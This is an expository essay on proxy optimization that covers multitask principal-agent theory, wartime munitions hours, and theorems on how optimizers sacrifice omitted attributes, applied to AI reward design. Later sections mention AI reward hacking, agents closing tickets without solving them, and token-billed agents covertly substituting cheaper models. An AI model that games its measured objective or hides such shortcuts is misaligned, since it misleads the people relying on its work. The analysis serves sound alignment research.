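# Complementary and competing attributes in models of proxy optimization

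## Measured goals and the things they leave out

Proxy optimization is the pursuit of a measurable goal in place of a larger goal that is hard to measure in full. Schools that care about education track test scores, people who care about their health count steps, and governments that care about welfare watch GDP. The philosopher Neth starts from examples like these in *Against Proxy Optimization*. In each example, the number measures only part of what matters.

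Economists encountered this problem when studying pay. An employer who pays for the part of a job that is easy to count has to consider how the worker will treat the other parts. AI researchers faced the same difficulty when writing explicit goals for machines. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), a paper on AI risk, describes the two problems as closely related.

Formal models disagree about what happens to the unmeasured parts of a goal when someone optimizes hard for a proxy. In some models they deteriorate severely, while in others they improve because the proxy cannot rise far without them. The result depends mostly on whether the measured and unmeasured attributes compete or complement each other, and both relationships can exist in a single factory.

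### A bonus for every shell

During the First World War, Britain's Ministry of Munitions bought some of its shells under contracts that covered a firm's costs and added a bonus for each shell. This gave the firm's manager a reason to want more shells, but the bonus did not depend on the workers' health.

Making more shells could harm workers' health, because the obvious way to do it was to lengthen the shift. Early in the war, employers commonly kept men at work for 70 to 90 hours a week (Pencavel, 2014, *The Productivity of Working Hours*). Thomas Loveday, who gathered sickness rates from munitions factories for a government committee, concluded that long hours, and especially Sunday work, did workers serious harm.

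Making more shells could also require healthy workers, since exhausted people produce less. Pencavel took the committee's records for one large factory, 122 weekly observations on four groups of workers, and fitted a curve of output against hours. Output rose in proportion to hours up to 49 hours a week, then more and more slowly until it peaked at about 63. A 70-hour week produced about as much as a 56-hour week. For the same weekly hours, losing Sunday as a day of rest cut output by about ten percent. Pencavel (2016), in *Recovery from work and the productivity of working hours*, adds that the harm from long hours carries over into the next week, because workers have too little time to recover.

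These records are old and few, and they link output to hours, probably through fatigue, rather than directly to health. They may also understate the fatigue, since workers whom long hours had made ill were at home and not in the data. *Health Information, Treatment, and Worker Productivity* (2021) describes a cleaner test of health itself, an experiment on a Nigerian sugarcane plantation that randomized the week in which piece-rate workers were offered malaria testing and treatment. Weekly earnings rose by 11 to 13 percent over the following weeks, and under piece rates earnings follow output fairly closely. Treatment accounts for only part of the gain. Workers who tested negative also earned more, partly because they moved to better-paid tasks once they knew they were well.

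Output and health therefore conflict below 63 hours a week, where a manager who wants only shells gains by lengthening the week. Above 63 hours, the same manager gains by shortening it, which also helps workers' health. On these estimates, employers who ran 70-hour weeks set hours too long even for maximizing output. Because output depends on health, workers have some protection, but only where the manager knows about this dependence and acts on it.

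### The vocabulary

An *attribute* is one aspect of an outcome that someone cares about, such as the number of shells, their quality, or the health of the people who make them. A *measured attribute* is part of the goal given to the optimizer, and an *unmeasured attribute* is left out of it. The term "unmeasured" is a little loose, because people may be able to measure an attribute and still leave it out of the goal. Loveday, for example, had sickness figures, but the contractor's bonus did not depend on them.

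The *proxy objective* is the goal the optimizer receives, and it contains only measured attributes. The models discussed here mostly concern proxies that go wrong by omitting attributes. Neth notes that a proxy might also go wrong by including every attribute but weighing them badly, or by tracking something that nobody values for itself but that correlates with what people do value.

The *principal* is the party whose interests the work should serve, and the *agent* is the person or machine that acts for the principal. In the munitions case, the manager is the agent and the Ministry is the principal, assuming it wanted healthy workers as well as shells, as its appointment of a committee to look after them suggests. Economists more often treat the worker as the agent. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991), the standard treatment of jobs with several parts, gives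 the example of a production worker on piece rates who produces more units at the expense of quality or neglects the machine.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018), in *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, applied these terms to AI. The designer becomes the principal, the AI system becomes the agent, and the reward function, the formula that scores the system's behavior, replaces the contract. They point out that, unlike a human agent, who has their own wishes, an AI system starts with the goal its designer wrote down, so the conflict of interest arises where that goal differs from what the designer actually wants.

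The *feasible set* contains every combination of attributes achievable with the available means. The *frontier* is its edge, where one attribute can rise only if another falls. Suppose that health declines steadily as hours lengthen, and that nothing else about the factory changes. Then the 70-hour week is feasible but not on the frontier, because a 56-hour week produces as many shells and leaves the workers healthier. From 63 hours downward the factory is on the frontier, and every further gain in health means fewer shells. An agent who seeks only shells will settle at 63 hours, where the workers are healthier than at 70 but quite possibly less healthy than the principal would like.

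Economists do most of this reasoning at the margin. A *marginal* quantity is the change that comes from one more unit of something. In a 60-hour week, the sixtieth hour adds very few shells, even though the average hour still yields plenty. When output depends on several things, the marginal effect of one is a *partial derivative*. If *Q* is output and *h* is hours, ∂*Q*/∂*h* is the rate at which output rises with hours while everything else, including health, stays fixed.

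Two attributes are complements if an increase in one raises the marginal contribution of the other. Hours and health are complements in production if an extra hour from a healthy worker adds more output than an extra hour from a sick one, so that the marginal product of hours, ∂*Q*/∂*h*, rises with health. Marginal and average products are easy to confuse, and Equitable Growth's *Has David Autor Gotten Himself Hopelessly Confused* criticizes an economist of automation for doing so. A front-end loader greatly increases the average construction worker's output, but loaders and workers are complements only if more loaders increase what one additional worker would add.

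### Effort, production and preferences

The words "complement" and "substitute" cause a good deal of confusion in this subject because economists use them for three different kinds of relation.

Tasks can be linked through the agent's own effort. A manager who spends the day driving production may have little energy left for ventilation, meals and first aid. The two tasks are then substitutes, because more work on one makes work on the other more burdensome. They could equally be complements, since a manager who walks the floor to check output will also notice who looks ill. Holmstrom and Milgrom build their model of pay on this private cost of effort, and their formula for the best pay rate depends on how the tasks interact in the agent's cost, not in the principal's benefit.

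The production process also links output and health, and would do so even if the manager never tired. The two compete because workers can't sleep while they are at the bench, and money spent on lathes can't be spent on a canteen. They can also complement each other, since healthier cutters supplied more labor in the malaria experiment. When AI researchers model the problem, they tend to place the whole interaction between attributes in the production process. In *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021), the robot has no effort cost. A constraint on which states of the world are feasible forces the trade-offs, and a separate function represents what the human wants, including wants that no feasible state could satisfy.

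That separate function represents people's preferences. Two attributes are complements in value if having more of one makes people want the other more, and substitutes in value if more of one makes up for less of the other. For example, a commuter may hardly mind a slower train if the fare drops. By contrast, King Midas, whose story opens Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper, starved when his food turned to gold, because no amount of gold could replace food.

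How much a loss in one attribute hurts people depends on whether a gain in another can make up for it. Suppose a push for output moves a factory from five units of output and five of health to nine of output and one of health. If people care about the sum, they lose nothing, because it stays at ten. If they need both, so that the smaller number determines how well off they are, the same change takes them from five to one.

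Mixing up the senses of "substitute" and "complement" reverses conclusions. If output and health are substitutes in the agent's effort, a stronger reward for output draws effort away from health and harms it. If they are substitutes in value, the extra output compensates for some of that harm. If they are complements in effort or production, the agent has a reason to look after health, which is unmeasured. Complementarity in value makes losing health worse for the principal but does nothing to prevent it. Someone who infers that a gold-maximizer will take care of food because people want both has confused complements in value with complements in effort or production. The agent pursues the proxy objective, which does not include the principal's preference for food.

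Preferences can still matter in one case, when the measured attribute consists of other people's choices, as sales do. What customers want then affects how many sales the agent can make, so their preferences become part of the production process. They matter only to the extent that customers can see what they are buying and act on it.

The same activities can also be complements for the principal and substitutes for the agent, a case MacDonald and Marx (2001) study in *Adverse Specialization*. The principal needs all of the activities done, but the agent would rather concentrate on one. MacDonald and Marx's solution is to reserve large rewards for success on several dimensions together, so that the agent comes to treat the activities as complements too. This requires the principal to observe success on each dimension, which the principal cannot do when an attribute is unmeasured.

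It is safest, then, to keep "competing" and "complementary" for effort and production, and to say "in value" whenever preferences are the subject.

### Two predictions, and AI systems with economic targets

The principal can intensify pursuit of the proxy objective by raising the *incentive strength* (how much the agent's reward increases per unit of the measured attribute) or by hiring a more capable agent. According to a textbook from Saylor Academy, a stronger incentive for one action also affects other actions, increasing those that are complements and reducing those that are substitutes.

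Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove a severe version of the pessimistic result. When every attribute draws on shared resources, an optimizer that reaches the best state for its proxy pushes each omitted attribute to its lowest possible level. The optimistic prediction applies where the unmeasured attribute helps to produce the measured one, because the agent then has a reason to raise the unmeasured attribute, at least until the gain in the proxy no longer justifies the resources used. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) takes the middle position that a proxy need not become harmful under optimization and that the outcome depends on the measure, the available choices and the environment. That is surely correct, but it does not settle which outcome to expect in a given case.

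The most important case here is an AI system that targets sales, profit, or engagement (the time and attention that users give to a service). These economic targets are unusually broad. A company with sick staff and angry customers tends to lose money, so profit reflects many things that people care about without anyone having to list them. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that a system for tagging photographs on a social network might also receive rewards tied to the size of the network, advertising revenue, employee retention, and the avoidance of bad publicity. Tags that offended widely shared values would probably hurt all of these. The suggestion assumes that the unmeasured attributes are complementary to the economic ones.

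There are reasons to doubt the bet. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield themselves cite research suggesting that a network that optimizes for short-term clicks may damage long-term engagement, and Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell partly blame engagement rankings for clickbait, misinformation and addiction. Christiano raises the broadest version of this worry in his 2019 essay *What failure looks like*, arguing that machine learning will make people better at getting "what we can measure" and that the result could be a slow catastrophe.

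Whether a profit-seeking AI system will look after product quality, customers' trust and workers' health depends on how much each contributes to profit and over what period the system counts its gains. For workers' health, it also depends on whether the business still needs the workers. Malaria among cane cutters, for example, reduces a plantation's output only while people cut the cane. The question is which of these attributes complement an economic target, which compete with it, and whether this changes as AI systems become more capable.

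## How paying for one task changes effort on another

Teachers drill pupils in basic skills and teach them to think for themselves, but standardized tests measure only the basic skills fairly well and barely measure the thinking. Opponents of paying teachers by test scores expect the teaching of thinking to suffer, while supporters expect teachers to work harder overall. Holmstrom and Milgrom opened their 1991 paper with this dispute and built a model in which either side can be right. Which side is right, and how large a bonus a sensible school would offer, depend on whether putting more effort into one kind of teaching makes effort on the other harder or easier for the teacher.

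### Efforts, signals and pay

The agent chooses a list of efforts, *t* = (*t*₁, …, *t*ₙ), one for each task. These efforts bring the principal a benefit *B*(*t*) and cost the agent *C*(*t*), the money equivalent of the fatigue, boredom and lost time. The principal cannot see effort, only signals of it. When only the first task is measured, the signal is *x* = *t*₁ + ε, where ε is random noise with variance σ². A test score, for example, reflects both teaching and luck. Pay is linear in the signal, with a fixed salary β plus a bonus α for every unit of *x*, so α is the incentive strength.

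Holmstrom and Milgrom had shown in earlier work that linear pay is the best arrangement when an agent works continuously and can watch the results accumulate. Holmström's (2016) Nobel lecture, *Pay For Performance and Beyond*, illustrates the reason with a salesperson who earns a bonus for reaching a monthly target. Once the target is secured or out of reach, the salesperson gains by delaying sales until the next month. A commission on every sale removes this incentive to delay.

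Noise matters because most people dislike risky pay. The model captures this with a coefficient of risk aversion, *r*: the agent values an uncertain income at its average minus ½*r*α²σ². Doubling the bonus therefore quadruples the cost of risk. The principal ends up bearing that cost, since the agent will refuse the job unless the salary makes up for it. The salary only divides the gains between the two parties, so the best contract is the one that maximizes their joint surplus,

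*B*(*t*) − *C*(*t*) − ½*r*α²σ²,

given that the agent will choose *t* to suit himself or herself.

### The agent's response

The agent adds effort to each task until one more unit costs as much as it pays. If *C*ᵢ(*t*) is the marginal cost of task *i* at effort levels *t*, and αᵢ is the task's bonus, then αᵢ = *C*ᵢ(*t*) for every task on which the agent spends some effort. Differentiating these conditions shows that the matrix of second derivatives of the cost function, [*C*ᵢⱼ], converts a small change in efforts into the change in bonuses that would produce it. The inverse of that matrix gives the agent's response to a change in bonuses.

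With two tasks the inverse is easy to work out by hand. Let task 1 be the measured one and task 2 the unmeasured one, so that *C*₁ = α and *C*₂ = 0. When the principal raises α, the agent does more of task 1, but *C*₂ has to stay at zero. This requires *C*₁₂d*t*₁ + *C*₂₂d*t*₂ = 0, or

d*t*₂/d*t*₁ = −*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂.

The cross-term *C*₁₂ is the change in the marginal cost of one task when the agent does a little more of the other. It is positive for competing tasks and negative for complementary ones. For example, drilling can make a discussion easier to plan by showing the teacher which pupils don't understand the material. *C*₂₂ is always positive, because the marginal cost of a task rises as the agent does more of it. A bonus for the measured task therefore lowers effort on the unmeasured task if the two compete and raises it if they are complementary.

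The same algebra gives the response of the measured task itself, d*t*₁/dα = 1/(*C*₁₁ − (*C*₁₂)²/*C*₂₂).

### The best bonus

Now take the principal's side. One more unit of measured effort brings a benefit *B*₁ directly. It also changes unmeasured effort by −*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂ units, each worth *B*₂. Against this, the extra unit costs the agent α, since *C*₁ = α, while the shift in task 2 costs nothing at the margin, since *C*₂ = 0. The larger bonus also adds risk, at a cost of *r*σ²α(*C*₁₁ − (*C*₁₂)²/*C*₂₂) for each extra unit of effort. Setting the benefits equal to the costs and solving for α gives Holmstrom and Milgrom's equation 7:

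α = (*B*₁ − *B*₂*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂) / (1 + *r*σ²(*C*₁₁ − (*C*₁₂)²/*C*₂₂)).

The numerator is the full value of a unit of measured effort, including its effect on the other task. Competition between the tasks reduces that value and complementarity increases it. The denominator reduces the bonus to allow for risk. The reduction is largest when the agent is very averse to risk, when the signal is noisy, or when effort responds so little to the bonus that it would add a lot of risk for little extra work.

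The formula does not contain *B*₁₂, the cross-term of *B*. Basic skills and independent thinking may well reinforce each other in a pupil's later life, which would make *B*₁₂ positive, but the school does not pay the teacher for *B*. *B*₁₂ matters only indirectly, because *B*₁ and *B*₂ depend on how much of each task the agent does.

If pupils who think well also scored better, the signal would depend on both efforts, and a bonus for scores would indirectly pay the teacher for teaching thinking. In the general version of the model, the agent chooses each effort so that its marginal cost equals the bonus times that effort's contribution to the signal. An unmeasured attribute can therefore gain from a bonus in two ways, by making the measured work less burdensome or by raising the measure itself.

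### A worked contract

Suppose the teacher's cost is

*C* = ½*t*₁² + ½*t*₂² + γ*t*₁*t*₂ − ½*t*₂

and the school's benefit is *B* = *t*₁ + *t*₂, so that it values both kinds of teaching equally. The number γ is the cross-term *C*₁₂. The last term in the cost means that the teacher enjoys some of the unmeasured work, and with no drilling to do would put in half a unit of it for no extra pay. Equation 7 becomes

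α = (1 − γ) / (1 + *r*σ²(1 − γ²)).

Without noise, the best bonus is 0.5 if the tasks compete with γ = 0.5, and 1.5 if they are complementary with γ = −0.5. In the complementary case, the school pays 1.5 for a unit of drilling that is worth 1 by itself because each unit also brings half a unit of teaching pupils to think. The school can recover the money through a lower salary.

The efforts that the teacher chooses at each bonus, with negative effort ruled out, are as follows.

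| Bonus α | Competing: measured *t*₁ | Competing: unmeasured *t*₂ | Complementary: measured *t*₁ | Complementary: unmeasured *t*₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.5 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.67 | 1.33 |
| 1.5 | 1.50 | 0 | 2.33 | 1.67 |

When the tasks compete, a bonus below 0.25 has no effect, because the teacher is already busy with discussions and the bonus is too small to justify the added effort of drilling. Above 0.25, effort on the unmeasured task falls steadily, reaching zero when the bonus equals the full value of the measured task. When the tasks are complementary, effort on the unmeasured task rises over the whole range of bonuses.

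Noise lowers both bonuses. With *r*σ² = 1, equation 7 gives about 0.29 for competing tasks and 0.86 for complementary ones. But the equation holds only where the agent does some of both tasks, and with competing tasks the school does better to drop the measured task altogether. A bonus of 0.29 produces about 0.05 units of drilling and leaves a joint surplus of 0.595, whereas a plain salary leaves 0.625. In this example, a bonus for competing tasks is worth paying only while *r*σ² is below about 0.44. Holmstrom and Milgrom make the general point that incentives carry a fixed cost. To get even a little of an unattractive task, the principal has to offer a bonus large enough to cover the cost of the first unit, and the full risk comes with that bonus.

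Competition between tasks makes a strong bonus harmful only if the agent would otherwise have done some of the unmeasured work. Without the unpaid half-unit in the example, a teacher with competing tasks would never teach thinking, whatever the bonus. The bonus would then displace nothing, and the best bonus without noise would be 1, the full value of the drilling.

### When a fixed wage is best

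Holmstrom and Milgrom's Proposition 1 is the extreme case of this reasoning. Their example is a contractor who remodels a house. The homeowner can easily check whether the work finishes on time, but cannot measure courtesy, attention to detail or helpful advice. Although delays are common and disruptive, home remodeling contracts seldom include a bonus for finishing on time, while contracts for commercial buildings often do.

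The proposition rests on three assumptions. First, the contractor's cost depends only on total effort, *C*(*t*₁ + *t*₂), so the tasks are perfect substitutes. Second, the contractor is content to work up to some positive amount *T* without a bonus, so cost is lowest at *T* and rises beyond it. Third, the unmeasured task is essential, meaning that *B*(*t*₁, 0) = 0 for any amount of *t*₁.

Suppose the homeowner pays a fixed wage. The contractor puts in *T* units and does not mind how to divide them between the tasks, so the homeowner can ask for the best division. *B* is positive at that division, and the surplus is *B* minus *C*(*T*).

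If the homeowner adds even a small bonus for speed, the contractor puts all the effort into speed, because effort costs the same on either task but only speed earns the bonus. The unmeasured task gets no effort, and the benefit drops to zero. The contractor's cost is at least *C*(*T*), because cost is lowest at *T*, and there may also be a cost of risk. The surplus is therefore lower than under a fixed wage.

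If the homeowner penalizes speed, the contractor spends all *T* units on the unmeasured task. The homeowner could have requested that division under the fixed wage without imposing any risk on the contractor. So neither a bonus nor a penalty for speed can beat the fixed wage, even if the contractor is indifferent to risk and the homeowner can measure speed perfectly.

This is the strongest theoretical case for weak incentives, and it depends heavily on the contractor's willingness to work for a flat wage. If *T* were zero, a fixed wage would produce no work and a bonus would produce only worthless work, so the parties would have no reason to sign a contract. It is hard to say how far this assumption holds for real workers. Many people on fixed salaries do work, but some do so because they hope to be promoted. Holmström points out that such hopes can distort effort in the same way as a bonus,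 because superiors see some achievements more easily than others.

The other assumptions are strong too. If the unmeasured task were useful but not essential, the homeowner might accept losing it in exchange for much more of the measured one. Holmstrom and Milgrom mention in a footnote that the bonus clauses may be missing for another reason. Homeowners often change the design halfway through, which would void any promise about the completion date.

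### Negative bonuses and other tools

Equation 7 allows a negative bonus. The numerator falls below zero when *B*₁ is less than *B*₂*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂, which happens when a unit of measured effort displaces unmeasured effort that is worth more. The principal would then want to charge the agent for doing something useful. This can make sense only if the agent would do some of the measured task for its own sake, since otherwise there is no effort to discourage. It also fails if the agent can freely hide output, because the agent would hide some to avoid the charge. In that situation the best bonus may be exactly zero, even for a valuable task with a perfectly reliable measure.

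When a task can be measured only poorly, the principal can encourage it in two ways. The principal can pay for results on the poor measure and accept the risk this imposes, or pay less for the competing task so that the agent gives up less by working on the poorly measured one. The right mix depends on how noisy the measure is and how strongly the tasks compete.

The principal can also change how tasks are divided among workers. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider two identical workers and a large number of small tasks. They find that each task should go to only one worker, because sharing it would expose both to the same risk. One worker should get all the tasks that are hardest to measure, and the other all the easiest. The principal can then tie the second worker's pay strongly to results, since that worker has no unmeasured work to neglect. In a school, this would mean that some teachers teach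 basic skills and are paid partly by results, while others teach discussion and writing on a salary. The solution assumes that the tasks can be separated. A factory cannot assign quantity to one worker and quality to another when both depend on how fast the same person works.

Employers can also restrict other activities instead of paying for performance. An employee who earns a large commission will not waste much time on private business, so the employer can allow it. An employee on a flat salary loses no pay by attending to private business and may spend most of the day on it. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that employers should forbid more when performance is hard to measure, and they think this partly explains the rigid rules of bureaucracies. In their model, employers may do best to ban even a valuable private activity if employees would easily spend too much time on it.

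Finally, the principal can give the agent the unmeasured returns by making the agent an owner. Someone who owns a shop gains from its reputation and loses if the equipment wears out, even though no contract mentions either. Strong rewards for current sales are then safe, and even necessary to keep the owner from being too cautious. At the time of the 1991 paper, McDonald's and Burger King owned about 30 percent of their restaurants and franchised the rest. Franchisees kept at least 90 percent of sales, while managers of company-owned restaurants typically had no explicit incentive pay.

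Anderson and Schmittlein's research on the American electronics industry, which both of Holmström's papers cite, fits the same pattern. Firms tended to employ their own salespeople where individual sales were hard to measure. Those employees earned fixed wages and could not sell other manufacturers' products, whereas independent representatives earned commission and could sell any manufacturer's products. These findings agree with the theory, but they concern which contracts firms choose and don't show how a bonus affects neglected tasks. Experiments on performance pay test that effect more directly.

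### Measures that reward the wrong thing

A bonus can also fail when the tasks do not interact at all. In *Incentive Contracts and Performance Measurement*, Baker (1992) showed that contracts that pay for something other than the principal's objective generally fall short of the ideal, even if the agent is risk-neutral. The size of the shortfall depends on how the performance measure relates to the objective.

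In an example from Holmström's lecture, honest work *t*₁ and manipulation *t*₂ raise the measure equally, so *x* = *t*₁ + *t*₂, but the principal values only the honest work, so *B* = *t*₁. The cost of effort is ½*t*₁² + ½*t*₂², with no cross-term. The agent responds to a bonus α by setting both efforts equal to α, so the surplus is α − α². The best bonus is therefore ½, which yields a surplus of ¼. If the principal could pay for honest work alone, the best bonus would be 1 and the surplus ½. The flawed measure thus halves the achievable surplus, even without noise or risk aversion.

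The values of the activities to the principal form one vector, and their weights in the measure form another. With these simple costs, the share of the ideal surplus that the best bonus can secure is the squared cosine of the angle between the two vectors. If they point the same way, the best bonus secures all of it. In the example, the angle is 45 degrees and the share is one half. At 90 degrees, the measure is useless and the best bonus is zero.

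Holmström sees this kind of manipulation in the scandal at Wells Fargo, an American bank that rewarded branch managers for selling additional products to existing customers. As the targets tightened, some managers opened accounts without the customers' knowledge. The accounts brought the bank about $2.6 million, but it paid $185 million in penalties and lost much of its reputation.

When a measure only omits an attribute, strong incentives do no harm as long as that attribute does not compete with what the principal pays for, and they help if it is complementary. When a measure rewards worthless activity such as manipulation, a stronger bonus always increases that activity, so the principal can only weaken the bonus or find a better measure.

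### An agent that does not tire

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that an AI agent need not dislike work, so the classical source of conflict, a preference for leisure, is absent. The written goal can still cause trouble. For example, an agent told to resolve support tickets quickly may close them without solving the problems.

Parts of Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula lose their meaning when there is no cost of effort. A system that maximizes its expected reward is indifferent to risk, so *r* is zero and the risk from noise is no longer a reason to keep a bonus weak. A small bonus may leave most of a teacher's unmeasured work intact because the teacher weighs it against fatigue. For a system with no cost of effort, any positive reward for a single measured quantity has the same effect if the system seeks nothing else. Doubling every reward, or dividing it by ten,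 does not change which course of action earns the most, so incentive strength matters only through the weight of one attribute relative to others.

Tasks still compete because computation is finite. If a system has *K* units of computation to divide between two tasks, every unit used on the measured task is unavailable for the other, much as in Proposition 1. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, replace the dislike of effort with a budget of this kind and derive the same neglect of unmeasured qualities. Their main model excludes complementarity, since each quality depends only on the effort devoted to it. They acknowledge that the neglect is milder where the same effort improves several qualities, as when careful reasoning makes an answer both more accurate and more coherent.

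Computation also costs money, which can create a conflict over effort like the one that arises from a human agent's private costs, such as fatigue. *Contracting for LLM Delegation* (2026) considers AI agents that charge by the token, the small unit of text that language models read and write. Such an agent gains by writing at length and overthinking simple problems, or by covertly running a cheaper model to save on its own costs.

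The case for weak incentives is harder to transfer to AI systems. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield take from Holmstrom and Milgrom the lesson that designers should sometimes leave an easily measured outcome out of the reward. They suggest that a self-driving car may need a smaller reward for speed so that a much less reliable reward for cooperating with other drivers can have its full effect. That works because the car still has some reward for cooperation, whereas Proposition 1 relies on an agent who does the unmeasured work willingly once the bonus is gone. A trained AI system may have a comparable disposition, and Wang and Huang allow for one by letting their agent give some weight to the principal's true objective. If that weight is zero and the reward covers only speed, removing the reward leaves the system with no reason to drive well.

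## Why models with omitted attributes predict sacrifice

Even a robot with unlimited effort has to trade attributes off against each other if the world cannot supply plenty of all of them at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell model this kind of scarcity. In their model, a human cares about *L* attributes of the world but can include only *J* of them in the robot's proxy objective, and the robot keeps changing the world as long as that objective goes up. They show that the omitted attributes end up as low as possible, but this result depends on the assumption that reducing any one attribute always makes room for more of any other.

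### The exchange behind the theorem

A state of the world is a list of numbers, *s* = (*s*₁, …, *s*_L), one for each attribute. The human's utility *U*(*s*) strictly increases with every attribute, while the proxy objective strictly increases with the measured attributes and does not depend on the others. Each attribute *i* has a lower bound *b*ᵢ. A state is feasible only if *C*(*s*) ≤ 0, where the constraint function *C* works like a budget. *C* is continuous and strictly increasing in every attribute, so increasing any attribute uses more resources. The robot may take any route through the feasible states, as long as the proxy eventually approaches its highest feasible value.

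By Theorem 1, if the robot settles at some state *s*\*, every unmeasured attribute is at its lower bound there. To prove this, suppose an unmeasured attribute *k* is above its lower bound at *s*\*. Because *C* is strictly increasing, the robot can lower *k* a little to free resources and use them to raise a measured attribute *j*. The new state is feasible and has a higher proxy value, since the proxy counts *j* and ignores *k*. The robot would therefore not have settled at *s*\*.

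The step where lowering *k* frees resources assumes that attributes compete. This assumption fails in the munitions factory above 63 hours a week, where worse health does not increase shell output, so the theorem does not apply to that factory. The assumption also excludes unrelated attributes. A shell-maximizer gains nothing by harming people who have no connection with the factory, but the model implies that it could always make more shells by doing so.

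One reviewer of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's paper for NeurIPS, a machine learning conference, complained that the assumptions of strict increase "are doing a lot of work" without much discussion. The reviewer paraphrased Theorem 1 roughly as follows: if moving in one direction always increases what you can gain in the others, you should move that way as far as possible. That summary is fair, and the theorem is correct, but nearly everything of interest is in the condition that moving one way always increases the possible gains in the others.

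### How bad the loss can get

Theorem 1 does not show that the human ends up worse off, and Neth gives a simple case in which the proxy does no harm. There are two attributes with *x* + *y* ≤ 5, the true utility is *x* + 2*y*, and the proxy is *y*. If both lower bounds are zero, the robot ends at *x* = 0 and *y* = 5, which is also the best state for the human because each unit of resources yields twice as much utility when spent on *y*. The designer was lucky to choose *y*, since with *x* as the proxy the robot would end at *x* = 5 and *y* = 0, the worst point on the frontier.

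Theorem 2 gives the condition under which no choice of proxy is safe. For every utility level *u*, the set of states with *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 and utility of at least *u* must be *compact*, meaning here that it does not extend to infinity in any direction. If you keep changing the world in one direction, you eventually reach a state that either violates *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 or has utility below *u*. The condition does not include the lower bounds, so it fails in the linear case, where *x* can fall forever while *y* rises by half as much. Every state on the line *x* + 2*y* = 4 has a utility of 4, and these states use fewer and fewer resources as *x* falls.

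If the condition holds, then for any proxy and any utility level *u*, the robot will push utility down to *u* or lower, provided that the lower bound of an unmeasured attribute is low enough. The proof starts from the state with the highest proxy value among the feasible states with a utility of at least *u*. This state exists because the set is compact. The same exchange, lowering *k* and raising *j*, gives a feasible state with a still higher proxy value. Since the robot moves toward the highest feasible proxy value, utility must eventually fall below *u*.

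The proviso about lower bounds matters, as another of Neth's examples shows. The constraint is 2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20, the lower bounds are zero, utility is *x* + *y*, and the proxy is *x*. Compactness holds, and the robot ends at about (4.25, 0). If it started at (3, 3), utility falls from 6 to 4.25. If it started at (2, 2), utility rises slightly, from 4 to 4.25, so the human gains from an incomplete proxy.

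Neth also considers the condition too strong in one respect, since it excludes every utility function with a lower bound, and a proxy can surely do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. Neth's first proposed replacement, *Balance*, requires only that at least one unmeasured attribute is above its minimum in the best feasible state. Together with Theorem 1, this implies that the robot does not reach the best state, but not that it leaves the human worse off than before.

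For designers who want to know whether compactness holds, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer a sufficient condition based on what they call *sensitivity*. The sensitivity of attribute *i* is

(∂*U*/∂*s*ᵢ) / (∂*C*/∂*s*ᵢ),

the utility that the human gains per unit of resources spent on that attribute. Their Proposition 1 has three requirements. Each attribute's sensitivity must never increase as the attribute grows, and must tend to zero. The marginal resource cost ∂*C*/∂*s*ᵢ must stay above some positive number. Finally, *U* and *C* must both be sums of separate terms, one for each attribute. Under these conditions, the robot keeps moving resources from attributes where they do more and more good to attributes where they do less and less. In the linear case, the sensitivities stay at 1 and 2 forever, so the proposition does not apply.

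The third requirement again rules out complementarity, because if *C* is a sum of separate terms, the resources needed for one more unit of output do not depend on the workers' health.

### A recommendation system in numbers

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a system that recommends content to users. The designer cares about four attributes: ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and the well-being of the community. Utility is the sum of the four. Because users' attention and screen space are limited, the model limits the sum of the attributes' squares to at most 100. Ad revenue and engagement quality are easier to measure than the other two, so the designer tells the system to maximize their sum.

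The best feasible state is (5, 5, 5, 5), with a total of 20. A robot that starts there and optimizes the two measured attributes ends at (7.07, 7.07, 0, 0), with a total of 14.1. This test is a little unfair because any change from the optimum is a loss. Suppose instead that the system starts with a chronological ranking at (2, 2, 6, 6), with plenty of diversity and well-being but little revenue. The robot might then pass through the following states.

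| Revenue and engagement quality (each) | Diversity and well-being (each) | Proxy | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| 3.74 | 6 | 7.5 | 19.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6 | 3.74 | 12 | 19.5 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

Utility at first rises with the proxy, because the robot is using spare resources and then correcting a real imbalance. It falls once the measured attributes overtake the unmeasured ones. A designer who stopped the robot at a proxy value of 10 would have been very pleased with the result. The last step is the worst trade-off, since the proxy gains about 0.14 while the unmeasured attributes lose 2.

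Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present this as a case of Theorem 2, but the constraint does not quite fit their assumptions. A sum of squares increases with an attribute only when the attribute is not negative. If diversity could be negative, a value of −5 would use as many resources as +5, so the robot would stop at zero instead of continuing to the lower bound. The example therefore needs lower bounds of zero, but then no state on the frontier has a total below 10, so utility cannot become arbitrarily low.

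In the example, the sum of squares also builds in the assumption that diversity only takes up space that advertising could use. A real company would have to investigate whether this is true, because varied content may keep users coming back and so bring in revenue.

### Freezing attributes or changing the proxy

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell propose two remedies. In one, the robot must hold every unmeasured attribute at its current level. Starting from (2, 2, 6, 6), it would then stop at the second row of the table, with a total of 19.5. Under this constraint, utility rises whenever the proxy does, provided the proxy weighs the measured attributes as the human does.

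The other remedy is to replace the proxy regularly. At each step the human chooses the *J* attributes with the highest sensitivity, lets the robot improve them for a short time, then chooses again. This works only if the robot is efficient, meaning that it never gives up an unmeasured attribute without a gain in a measured one. If the robot might wreck diversity for a trivial gain in revenue, the only safe instruction is to switch it off at once. The human can also combine the two remedies by repeatedly selecting the most and the least sensitive attribute while the robot freezes all the others. This process converges on the best feasible state if the utility and constraint functions are suitably curved.

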